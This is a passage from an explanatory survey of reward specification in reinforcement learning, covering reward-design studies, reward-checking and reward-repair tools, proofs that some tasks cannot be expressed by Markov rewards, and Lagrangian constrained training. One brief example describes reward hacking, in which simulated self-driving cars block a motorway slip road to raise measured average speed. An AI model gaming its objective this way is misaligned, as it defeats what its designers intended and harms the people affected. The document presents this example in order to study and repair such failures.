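Each of P25's rewards looks sensible on its own. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being hungry but not thirsty is tolerable, and being both is worst. But the agent maximises the total, and if food and water are nine steps apart, its best policy is to stay at the water and never eat. Staying there and drinking earns about 0.3 per step. If the agent goes for food instead, it earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps there, or 2.7. It can then eat for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, which earns about 10, but it loses 9 on the nine steps back, when it is hungry and thirsty. The trip earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if the agent never becomes thirsty on the way to the food.

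P23's reward function shows why the layout matters. Staying at the water earns 0.5 per step. By a rough calculation that allows for thirst on the way, going for food earns about 0.6 per step when food and water are three steps apart and about 0.4 when they are nine steps apart, so the reward function works in the easy layout and fails in the hard one. P23 had said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, yet P23's own reward function includes one. The true measure avoids the problem in every layout because an agent earns nothing while it is hungry.

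Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards add up over time. The people who trained a virtual animal in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* also used rewards to judge single actions, so expertise does not seem to remove the habit. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for methods that treat a written reward function as evidence of what the designer meant. A later case covers these methods.

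Almost all participants (97%) used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true measure alone. For two of the four algorithms in the earlier comparison, the true measure was the best of the 107 reward functions.

The study also reports that 68% of participants overfitted their reward functions, but this means 15 of the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice worked in the easy layout. The researchers counted a final choice as overfitted if, with at least one of three standard algorithms, a reward function the person had rejected gave 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs, or four steps in every 200. This is a low threshold, and a person who had tried four reward functions had about nine chances to reach it. Some of the losses were still large. One participant rejected a reward function that gave about 138,000 steps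 without hunger under DDQN and chose one that gave about 1,000.

### Tools that check or repair a written reward

Applying the eight checks by hand takes a lot of work, and Abouelazm and colleagues found no automatic framework that could validate a driving reward. Newer tools automate parts of this work.

In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which turns the check on preference orderings into a score. A person ranks some trajectories, the computer ranks them by return, and the score measures how closely the two rankings match. Computing it doesn't require training an agent. The score runs from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs.

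Their example again involves a car, with returns of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A policy that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The one disagreement is about whether a 10% risk of a crash is acceptable, but the score weights all pairs equally.

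In one test, 11 practitioners saw pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and picked the one from each pair that they expected to train the better agent. They were right 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. The ranking they worked from came from the task's true measure, which a designer would not have in practice.

Writing a reward function is harder than choosing between two finished ones. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of the reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. Agents trained with these reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% if not (p = 0.042). But the group without the score had only five members, and its standard error of 20 percentage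 points implies that one person's agents landed nearly every time and the other four people's almost never. If one more person in that group had succeeded, much of the gap would have closed. The score also saved little work, since people who had it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it.

Other tools change the reward function themselves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a faulty reward function and adds a learned correction. In one test case, the written reward is the average speed of traffic on a motorway, and the self-driving cars learn to block the slip road so that nobody can join. The method compares the trained agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, and collects feedback on which are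 better. If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method tries to leave the reward unchanged. Otherwise, it favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory, because reward hacking usually arises when a designer has rewarded something too highly.

After several rounds of training and comparison, the repaired reward functions did as well as or better than every alternative, including rewards learned entirely from comparisons, in four simulated tasks. The method repairs the reward function during training, so the agent has to misbehave in a simulator first. The comparisons also came from a known true reward function, not people.

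Some tasks have no safe or affordable environment in which an agent can misbehave. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method for these tasks. A language model proposes what the reward function should measure. A program then invents outcomes to compare, such as fewer critical Covid cases under a long strict lockdown or more cases under looser rules. A language model chooses between them based on a written description of the aims, and the program calculates weights from those choices.

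For one insulin-dosing task, the resulting reward function had an alignment score of 0.85 against the true one, compared with 0.27 for a reward function that a language model wrote directly from the same description. However, the method did worse than direct writing in one traffic task, and in one pandemic task it scored only 0.32 even with an unrealistically detailed description. People have not yet tried judging such invented outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

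Trial and error can also be automated. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), an AI agent writes a batch of candidate reward functions, the system trains an agent on each one, and the AI agent studies the training records before writing the next batch. This saves the designer time, but it still tunes the reward function to the results of particular training runs, which is how overfitting arises.

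## "Always move in the same direction": a task that no reward function can express

In the previous two cases, the designers often chose poor reward values for tasks that better values could have expressed. For some tasks, no suitable values exist. An editor may accept British or American spelling but not a mixture. A software team may let an agent indent code with either tabs or spaces, but not both. In an example from Abel and colleagues, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Any of the options is acceptable if it is used consistently, but a reward that depends only on the current step cannot enforce consistency.

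This matters because much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004: everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. If the hypothesis holds without conditions, someone who cannot find a good reward function for a task only has to keep looking.

### When a reward function expresses a task

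Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what a task is. For each of their three answers, which the first section introduced, Abel and colleagues say exactly when a reward function expresses the task:

- For a set of acceptable policies, every acceptable policy must have the highest possible expected return from the starting state, and every other policy must have less. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in return, provided that each one beats every unacceptable policy.
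- For an ordering of policies, the expected returns must follow the ordering.
- For an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, the returns of the trajectories must follow it.

They proved that, for each of these three kinds of task, some environments have a task that no Markov reward function can express. Abel and Ho later summarised this result as applying to every environment, but a world with only one state is an exception, because the specifier can give 1 point for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

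### The proof with two rooms

The proof needs only two states and two actions. An example is a cleaning robot that works in two rooms, one on the left and one on the right. In each room it either vacuums or mops, and then it moves to the other room whichever it did. The owner wants the robot to vacuum one room and mop the other, and does not mind which room gets which.

A Markov reward function for this robot consists of four numbers. Let vacuuming earn a in the left room and c in the right, and let mopping earn b in the left room and d in the right. The robot starts on the left and repeats the same two steps forever, so the rewards from one round determine how the policies rank.

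| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Return from one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Mop | Yes | a + γd |
| Mop | Vacuum | Yes | b + γc |
| Vacuum | Vacuum | No | a + γc |
| Mop | Mop | No | b + γd |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be larger. So no choice of the four numbers can express the task, even in the looser sense.

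Abel and colleagues reach the same result with an argument that does not depend on how the robot moves between the rooms. Whether an action is optimal in a state depends on the rewards and transitions from there on, not on what the robot did earlier. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then vacuuming and mopping are both optimal in each room. The robot can then choose either action in either room without losing reward, so all four policies are optimal.

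The same reasoning applies to the grid. Each state is a cell, and the acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down". Suppose the robot may start in any cell and all four policies are optimal from each one. Then every direction is optimal in every cell, so a robot that zigzags earns as much reward as one that goes straight.

The result is less damaging if the robot always starts in the same cell in the middle of the grid. The specifier can then give 0 for each move directly away from the starting cell and −1 for any other move, which makes the four straight runs the only best trajectories. The task is still inexpressible under the formal definition, but only because a policy also covers cells that the robot never reaches, and policies that differ only in those cells earn the same reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* distinguishes such cases from the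 two-room case and treats policies that produce identical behaviour as equally good. The two-room case is the stronger counterexample because the robot continually visits both rooms.

### A program that finds a reward function or reports that none exists

A specifier does not have to search by trial and error to find out whether a task is expressible. Abel and colleagues give a method that takes the environment's transition probabilities, the discount factor and a list of acceptable policies:

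1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, which are still unknown.
2. Do the same for the neighbours, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
3. Require that all acceptable policies have the same return and that every neighbour falls short of it by at least some amount ε.
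4. Look for the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε can be above zero, those rewards express the task. If it cannot, no reward function does.

This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Checking only the neighbours saves a lot of work, because 20 states and 4 actions give about a trillion policies, but each acceptable policy has at most 60 neighbours. The shortcut is safe because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever making it worse. A series of such changes from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one has to pass through a neighbour, so no unacceptable policy can be better than all the neighbours.

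In the two-room task, the neighbours are the two unacceptable policies. Step 3 would require the two sums to differ, but they are equal, so ε cannot exceed zero and the program reports failure.

The method is efficient only if rewards may take any value. Abel and colleagues show that when every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward function fits a given ordering of policies is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably does not exist. The method also requires the specifier to list every acceptable policy. Someone who could do this for delivering a suitcase, including what the robot should do in rooms it will hardly ever enter, would have little need for an agent that works out a policy.

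When such a list does exist, the resulting reward function can work well. In a small grid with a goal cell and a fire cell, where the robot slipped sideways on 35% of its moves, the specifier accepted two policies that were extremely cautious near the fire. An agent trained on the computed rewards quickly learned one of them, while one trained on the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire learned slightly different behaviour.

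Abel and colleagues also used the program to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually with two policies per set, in an environment with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share that could be expressed was clearly higher under the looser definition, and it fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

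These results show that inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially built examples, but they are weak evidence about the tasks people care about. An environment of this size has 81 policies, and only 8 of them differ from a given policy in a single state. Most random pairs therefore differ in several states, and the agent can mix their actions into policies outside the pair. People rarely want two unrelated policies but none of their mixtures. The worrying tasks are those, like consistent spelling, where mixing two good solutions gives a bad one.

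A specifier who does not know the environment faces a further problem. Even if a reward function can express a task in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them. The proof uses three states and two actions. From the starting state, either action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the task is "take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2". In the first environment, action 1 then keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so an agent that follows the task ends up staying in state 1. In the second environment, the two actions swap effects, so the same policy keeps the agent in state 2. Rewarding state 1 works in the first environment and rewarding state 2 works in the second, but no single reward function works in both.

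The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state. If they could also depend on the action, giving 1 point for each correct action would express this task in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that there are similar tasks that even such rewards cannot express, but they did not prove it.

### Five conditions on what the specifier wants

The theorem shows that some tasks are inexpressible, but not which ones. Bowling and colleagues answer that question in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. These preferences don't depend on the environment, which only limits which histories can happen.

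Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward function, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent the preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. They have also written the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

| Axiom | In plain words | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The specifier can rank any two prospects or call them equally good. | Holding that justice and happiness cannot be compared |
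| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options does not change their order. | A limit on an average cost |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. | An outcome so bad that no chance of it is acceptable |
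| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two futures may weaken the preference between them but never reverses it. | Vacuuming one room and mopping the other |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to justify maximising expected utility. These four are enough to define a reward function, but the reward may depend on the whole history. If u(h) is the utility of the history h so far, the reward for the next step can be the amount by which that step raises u. Computing this reward can require a complete memory of what has happened, which the fifth axiom makes unnecessary.

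In symbols, let t be a single step and let A and B be two possible futures. The fifth axiom then amounts to

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Take A as mopping the right room and B as vacuuming it. If the robot has just vacuumed the left room, the owner prefers A, so the left side is positive and u(A) must be greater than u(B). If the robot has just mopped the left room, the owner prefers B, so u(B) must be greater than u(A). Both cannot be true.

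Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had used a similar axiom called memorylessness, under which an agent can ignore the past when it compares futures. Given the other four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to the fifth axiom if the discount factor in the fifth axiom may exceed 1.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that anyone who writes a Markov reward function commits to a goal that obeys all of the theorem's five axioms, even if the goal they had in mind does not. Later work accepts the theorem and builds on it. For example, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the hypothesis as settled on its own terms and examines whether it fits the open-ended process of evolution.

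### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

The axioms are hard to apply to a particular task. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead examined three broad kinds of task and found that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks of each kind. They required a reward function to rank all policies correctly, not only to pick out the best one.

Some tasks with several objectives cannot be expressed by a single reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single reward function can replace several, a weighted sum of them can too. This rules out most other ways of combining objectives. Suppose a robot serves two people and should do as well as possible for whichever is worse off. At each step it can give a point to one or the other. The right choice may depend on who has received less so far, but a Markov reward function always has an optimal policy that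 depends only on the current state.

Caution about risk raises the same difficulty. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2 million, although the gamble pays more on average. Economists model this with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the amount of money grows. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, a designer cannot get the same effect by adjusting the rewards so that each trajectory's return becomes, say, the logarithm of what it was. Two reward functions that rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order then give returns that differ only in scale and perhaps by an added constant. There are exceptions in environments where most trajectories are impossible, such as those where only one path leads to each state, so that the state records the whole past.

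Bowling and colleagues give an example in which reducing variance requires memory. An agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to take another 0 or 1. The specifier values the average total minus a penalty for its variance. Always taking 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Taking the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the second strategy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first number.

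Skalse and Abate call the remaining kind modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. The agent never has to go back, but it must not go through a door that locks behind it. In any one environment, a specifier can express this with ordinary rewards by finding every state with no way back and penalising it. They prove that no single reward function can express a modal task across all environments, unless the task does not really depend on what is possible. For example, if someone wedges the door open, the room behind it becomes acceptable, but the original reward function still penalises being there.

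They consider the list of forbidden states a poor solution because reinforcement learning is meant for environments that the specifier does not know in detail. They outline, but did not test, an alternative in which the agent learns how well it could get back from each state while it learns its main task. It receives less reward in states from which it could not get back.

### Why rewards cannot single out a randomised policy

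In rock, paper, scissors, no opponent can outguess a player who chooses each option with probability one third. No Markov reward function makes this the only optimal policy. A randomised policy is optimal only if every action it sometimes takes is optimal, and if rock, paper and scissors are all optimal, then so is playing rock every time. Skalse and Abate derive this from the general rule that a policy is optimal for a reward function exactly when, in each state, it chooses only from that state's set of optimal actions. The same rule gives a short proof that no Markov reward function can express "always move in the same direction".

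Designers who want an agent to behave randomly often add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. The agent then takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value, so three equally good moves get a probability of one third each. The bonus depends on the policy's probabilities as well as the state and action, so it falls outside the reward hypothesis. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives this exponential rule from axioms about how choice probabilities relate to the values of the options. It assumes that having a choice is valuable, so the designer still has to decide whether randomness is worth rewarding.

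### Using more than one reward

A specifier can use several numbers per step when one is too few. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the two-room task with two rewards and a minimum total for each. Mopping earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and vacuuming earns 0 on both. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first total must be at least 2 and the second at least −8, so the discounted total of mopping must be between 2 and 8. Never mopping gives 0 and always mopping gives 10, so both fail. Mopping only the left room gives about 5.3 and mopping only the right room about 4.7, so both pass.

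Miura proves that this works for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as no unacceptable policy behaves exactly like an acceptable one. The specifier may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, although fewer are often enough. The minimums can also allow behaviour that nobody considered. For example, a robot that tosses a coin in every room passes because its expected mopping total is 5, but half the time it treats both rooms the same way. These minimums are a form of constraint, which a later case covers.

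Several rewards can also express strict priorities. A specifier may feel that no amount of saved time justifies any extra chance of killing someone. This preference violates the continuity axiom, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that such preferences need two rewards in a fixed order of priority. The agent compares policies by their chance of staying safe and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. Optimal policies in this setting keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward.

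But exact ties are rare in practice, so a self-driving car with this specification would give up any benefit for the smallest reduction in risk. If staying in the garage is the safest option, it would never leave. The driving rewards in the previous case allowed far too much risk. But most people accept some risk, and a single reward with a large enough penalty can express that.

### Adding memory or asking for less

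The most direct reply to the theorem is to include the last action in the state. On the grid, the specifier can then give 0 for moving in the same direction as before and −1 for turning, so that only straight runs are optimal. In the two rooms, giving a point for using a different tool from last time also makes only the intended behavior optimal. Bowling and colleagues accept this as a solution. Abel and colleagues answer that they were asking what reward can express once the states are fixed, so a solution that changes the states answers a different question.

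Adding the last of four moves to the state of a 100-cell grid gives only about 400 states. If the task depended on the exact order of the last ten moves, the number of states would grow by a factor of about a million, and the agent would have much more to learn. The specifier also has to know what the state should record. Sutton and Barto's rule that the state should include whatever affects the future doesn't help, because the robot's last direction matters only to the specifier and has no effect on where the robot can go next.

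A reward machine adds memory through a short list of stages and rules for moving between them. The reward depends on the current stage as well as the current step. The grid task needs five stages, one for "not yet moved" and one for each direction. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), such a machine keeps just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so standard learning algorithms still work. Ordinary reward machines can produce only fixed rewards, but the paper extends them to rewards that vary at random.

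Another reply is that the specifier should choose one acceptable policy. Skalse and Abate confirm that a Markov reward function can make any single deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. In each state, the function gives 0 for the policy's action and −1 for every other action. The specifier can then ask for "always left" and drop the other three directions.

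This gives up the freedom that made the task abstract. If the owner of the two rooms asks for vacuuming on the left and mopping on the right, and the right room has a carpet, the robot will mop the carpet, even though the owner would have been just as happy with the opposite arrangement. The specifier also has to know a good policy in advance, which is often what the agent was supposed to find. These rewards also count every departure from the policy equally, so a robot that is still learning gets no guidance about which mistakes are worse. Mopping the carpet once would lower its reward as much as vacuuming the tiles once.

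## A video game character: constraints in place of penalty weights

A specifier may know how much time in lava is acceptable without knowing how many points to deduct for each second there. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) used such limits to train computer-controlled characters at La Forge, a research lab of the video game company Ubisoft. Their character has to reach a green tile in a small arena. On the way, it should look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

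### Searching for penalty weights

The usual approach subtracts a penalty for each unwanted behaviour:

reward = task reward − w₁ × (not looking) − w₂ × (in lava) − w₃ × (out of energy)

Each bracket is 1 on steps where the behaviour occurs and 0 on all others. The agent ignores the requirements if the weights are too low and neglects the tile if they are too high. Most designers set such weights by trial and error. Roy and colleagues instead tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times that scale, and trained one agent for every combination.

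| Requirements | Agents trained | Met the requirements and performed well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several (all 7 met the requirement) |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the tile, so the character looked at it enough with any of the weights. Avoiding lava interferes much more, and only two pairs of weights worked (0.1 with 2, and 0.25 with 1).

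Suitable weights may exist despite the zero in the last row. They may lie between the values on the grid, or the agents may have needed more than three million training steps each. But the search used about a billion steps in total and produced nothing usable, and a fourth requirement would have multiplied that total by seven.

### How the constrained version works

A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions, each of which has a limit. Like a reward function, a cost function gives a number for each step. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π, and J_k(π) is its expected total for cost k, the task is to

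maximise J_R(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k

where d_k is the limit on cost k. No amount of reward makes up for exceeding a limit, and an agent that is already below the limit gains nothing by reducing the cost further.

Standard learning algorithms maximise a single number. The Lagrangian method gives them one by combining the reward and the costs, using weights λ_k that change during training:

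L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k (J_k(π) − d_k)

The policy changes to make L larger, and the weights change to make it smaller, though they can't go below zero. In practice, training repeats three steps:

1. Train the agent for a while on the task reward minus each cost times its current weight.
2. Measure the costs that the agent now incurs.
3. Raise the weight of every cost that is above its limit, and lower the weight of every cost that is below it.

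OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a software library, gives the rule for the third step:

new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (measured cost − limit))

Suppose the character may look away from the marker 10% of the time, but the measured rate is 25%. With a step size of 0.5 and a weight of 1.0, the new weight is 1.0 + 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 1.075. The penalty for looking away is now slightly larger, so the agent has more reason to watch the marker. If the measured rate later falls to 4%, the weight drops by 0.03 to 1.045, and the tile matters a little more again. The penalty weights still exist, but the algorithm adjusts them within one training run, and the designer writes only the limits.

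### Why the designer can write a percentage

A limit is no easier to choose than a weight if nobody knows what its units mean. If the limit applies to the discounted sum of the forces in every collision, few people could say whether it should be 3 or 300. Some researchers first train an agent without constraints to find out which values are typical.

Roy and colleagues avoid this by allowing only costs that are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The average cost is then the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs. Discounting only scales this number. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a long episode (one run of the task), the discounts 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. A behaviour that occurs on a steady 10% of steps then has an expected total cost of 1, and dividing by 10 gives the frequency back. For the arena, the researchers simply averaged the costs over the latest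 2,000 steps. The designer can also turn a minimum into a maximum by swapping the 1 and the 0, so that "look at least 90% of the time" becomes "look away at most 10% of the time".

### Results in the arena and on a larger map

The full test in the arena added a speed limit and a limit on jumping. The second environment, OpenWorld, is a map about 30,000 times larger than the character, with buildings, mountains, tunnels and 50 pads that throw the character into the air.

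| Requirement | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 99% of episodes | At least 80% of episodes |
| Looks away from the marker | At most 10% of steps | At most 10% of steps |
| Off the ground | At most 40% | At most 40% |
| In lava | At most 1% | At most 0.1% |
| Below the minimum energy | At most 1% | At most 1% |
| Above the speed limit | At most 1% | Not used |

When only one of the five behavioural limits applied, the arena agents met it and solved the task within three million steps. When all five applied, they met the limits but never learned to reach the tile. They had settled on a trivial way to comply, and it was hard to change this behaviour without breaking a limit. A suitcase robot would be doing the same if it kept off the wet floor by never leaving the bedroom.

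Roy and colleagues solved the problem by making success a constraint as well. While the agent was failing to reach the tile, the weight on success grew, so the agent broke other limits for a time and corrected this later. Learning was fastest when the same weight also applied to the main reward, which includes small bonuses for getting closer to the tile. After ten million steps, these agents reached the tile and met all five limits. (Each measurement covered ten episodes from each of five training runs, which is too few to distinguish a success rate of 99% from one of 97%.)

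In OpenWorld, the agent met its four behavioural limits and completed the task after up to 50 million steps. The designers had asked for success in only 80% of episodes, a less demanding target than in the arena.

### Robots and language models

Researchers have since used the Lagrangian method on much larger models. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot based on camera images and a written instruction. In simulated homes, the robot incurred a cost of 1 for each unsafe event, such as getting stuck in a corner, damaging fragile objects or touching a hot stove. The three training methods compared as follows on the task of finding an object.

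| Training | Success rate | Average safety cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.2% | 12.4 |
| Task reward minus fixed penalties | 75.0% | 4.8 |
| Lagrangian method | 86.5% | 1.9 |

The researchers limited the total cost per episode instead of a frequency. They set the limit to 20% of the total for the agent trained only on the task, so they needed the preliminary training run that Roy and colleagues had avoided.

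*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds target frequencies to a popular algorithm for training language models. The algorithm generates several answers to the same prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. If a designer combines the reward and costs before this division, changing one weight changes the spread, and therefore the influence of every other term. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the weights.

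They tested this on a model that plans routes for a car. The car had to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable surface and go in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. Training raised the share of scenes in which it stayed on the drivable surface from 78.9% to 92.8%, compared with 76.5% for the best fixed weights. The car avoided causing collisions in 95.7% of scenes and drove in the right direction in 98.9%. All three figures are below the target, and in a second set of artificial scenes they were between 83% and 90%, so setting a target does not ensure that the agent reaches it.

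For school maths problems, the researchers rewarded short answers and made correctness a constraint, which kept the model from sacrificing correctness for brevity. The largest model solved 88.7% of the problems, compared with 76.8% under an earlier method that trained on several rewards and produced answers half as long.

Other work has changed what the method needs as input or when it runs:

- Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, taught a six-wheeled robot with telescopic legs to stand up using only constraints, with no reward function.
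- Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, used people's separate judgements of helpfulness and safety to train models that handle text and images. Safety improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%.
- Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged. They estimate the weight from a small set of examples, then use it to choose among the answers that the model generates.

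### Averages can hide bad episodes

A 1% limit on the average time an agent spends in lava allows it to touch lava briefly in every episode or to spend one whole episode in a hundred there. The difference hardly matters in a game, but a robot that stays within an average limit can still do serious damage in a single episode.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a low average does not rule out frequent bad cases. Suppose the average damage must not exceed 1, and any damage above 5 is unacceptable. If one case in ten has damage of 10 and the others have none, the average is 1, yet 10% of cases are unacceptable. When they train language models on new tasks, they therefore limit the share of safety examples on which the model gets worse by more than a set amount, to 5% in their main experiments. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a separate limit for each example,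 because a model can meet an average limit while failing on unusual or difficult inputs.

A game designer could similarly assign a cost of 1 to any episode that contains lava. The limit would then apply to the share of such episodes, though it would still permit some.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) replaces the trade-off between reward and average cost with a learned estimate of whether the robot can still stay safe from where it is. Training improves task performance when the robot can stay safe, and otherwise only steers it back to safety. Across five simulated tasks, the share of runs that reached the goal without any violation was 13 percentage points higher than with the *SafeVLA* method. The paper reports 57% lower safety costs, but its results table gives 47% if each task counts equally, or 55% if the costs are summed across tasks. Even with the new method, between 32% and 68%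 of runs reached the goal safely, so the estimate is far from guaranteeing a safe, successful run.

### Limits that cannot all hold

A designer can write limits that no policy can meet together. In an extreme test, Roy and colleagues required the character never to touch the ground. The weight on this constraint kept growing until learning collapsed, and the agent did not recover when they replaced the limit with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. They now scale the reward and constraint weights to add up to 1, which kept training stable in the same test. But the designer still can't tell whether a limit is impossible or the agent just hasn't learned to meet it, whereas solving the linear program for inexpressible tasks reveals when no solution exists.

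Even when the limits are feasible, the weight may rise too far before the agent responds, then fall too far. Existing Lagrangian methods often oscillate like this and break their limits, according to *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's correction, borrowed from control engineering, reduced violations by up to 74%. The starting weight and the step size also matter. According to OmniSafe, high values can lead to low reward, and low values to broken limits. Designers who stop tuning penalty weights may therefore have to tune these settings instead.

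### When the best policy tosses a coin

Suppose a route through lava earns 10 points and puts the character in lava on 2% of its steps, while a lava-free route of the same length earns 8. If the character may spend at most 1% of its steps in lava, the best policy takes each route half the time, which earns 9 points on average and exactly meets the limit.

No fixed penalty weight makes this policy the only best one, because no single reward can do that for a randomised policy. The lava route is better below a certain weight, and the dry route is better above it. At exactly that weight the two routes tie, so always taking the lava route scores as well as the randomised policy, even though it breaks the limit.

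*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the ordinary Lagrangian method can fail for this reason. The paper's solution is to include the current weights in the agent's state and keep updating them while the agent acts. In the example, time in lava would raise the weight until the agent switched to the dry route, and the weight would then fall until the agent switched back.

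### Someone still has to write the detectors

In his thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) recommends constraints as the default way to specify a task. For each requirement, designers set a limit and write a program that detects the behaviour. Training takes longer because the weights have to adapt, but he found that designers save more time by not repeatedly revising the reward function.

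A detector for lava is easy to write in a game because the software knows what the character is standing on. *SafeVLA* had to define five kinds of hazard by hand for its robot, which also had to encounter them during training. A robot trained with the same method in simple rooms without these hazards had nearly three times the safety cost.

Tayal and Nambi use a vision-language model in place of handwritten detectors. For some of their robots, the model rates each camera image on five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. When the researchers replaced these ratings with a yes-or-no signal that only registered collisions, success fell in three of four tasks, because the signal gave no warning before a crash. But they had to choose by hand how much each question counts, so the detector reintroduces some of the weights that constraints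 were meant to remove.

Some requirements have no obvious limit. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, accepts that penalties may suit soft preferences without a clear threshold. Requirements can also be hard to measure. Roy's example is a character that plays "in an entertaining manner". A designer may recognise entertaining play on sight but be unable to write a program that detects it.

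## "Eventually reach the target": tasks written in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can require one event to happen before another. A limit on how often something happens can keep a character out of lava, but it can't specify the order of events. Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 to specify how computer systems should behave, and researchers later used it to define tasks for learning agents. A formula combines propositions, which are true or false at each step, with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four temporal operators.

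| Operator | Meaning | Suitcase example |
|---|---|---|
| X a (next) | a is true at the next step | X landing: the robot's next move takes it to the landing |
| G a (always) | a is true now and at every later step | G ¬wet: the robot is never on the wet floor |
| F a (eventually) | a is true now or at some later step | F delivered: the suitcase reaches the study at some point |
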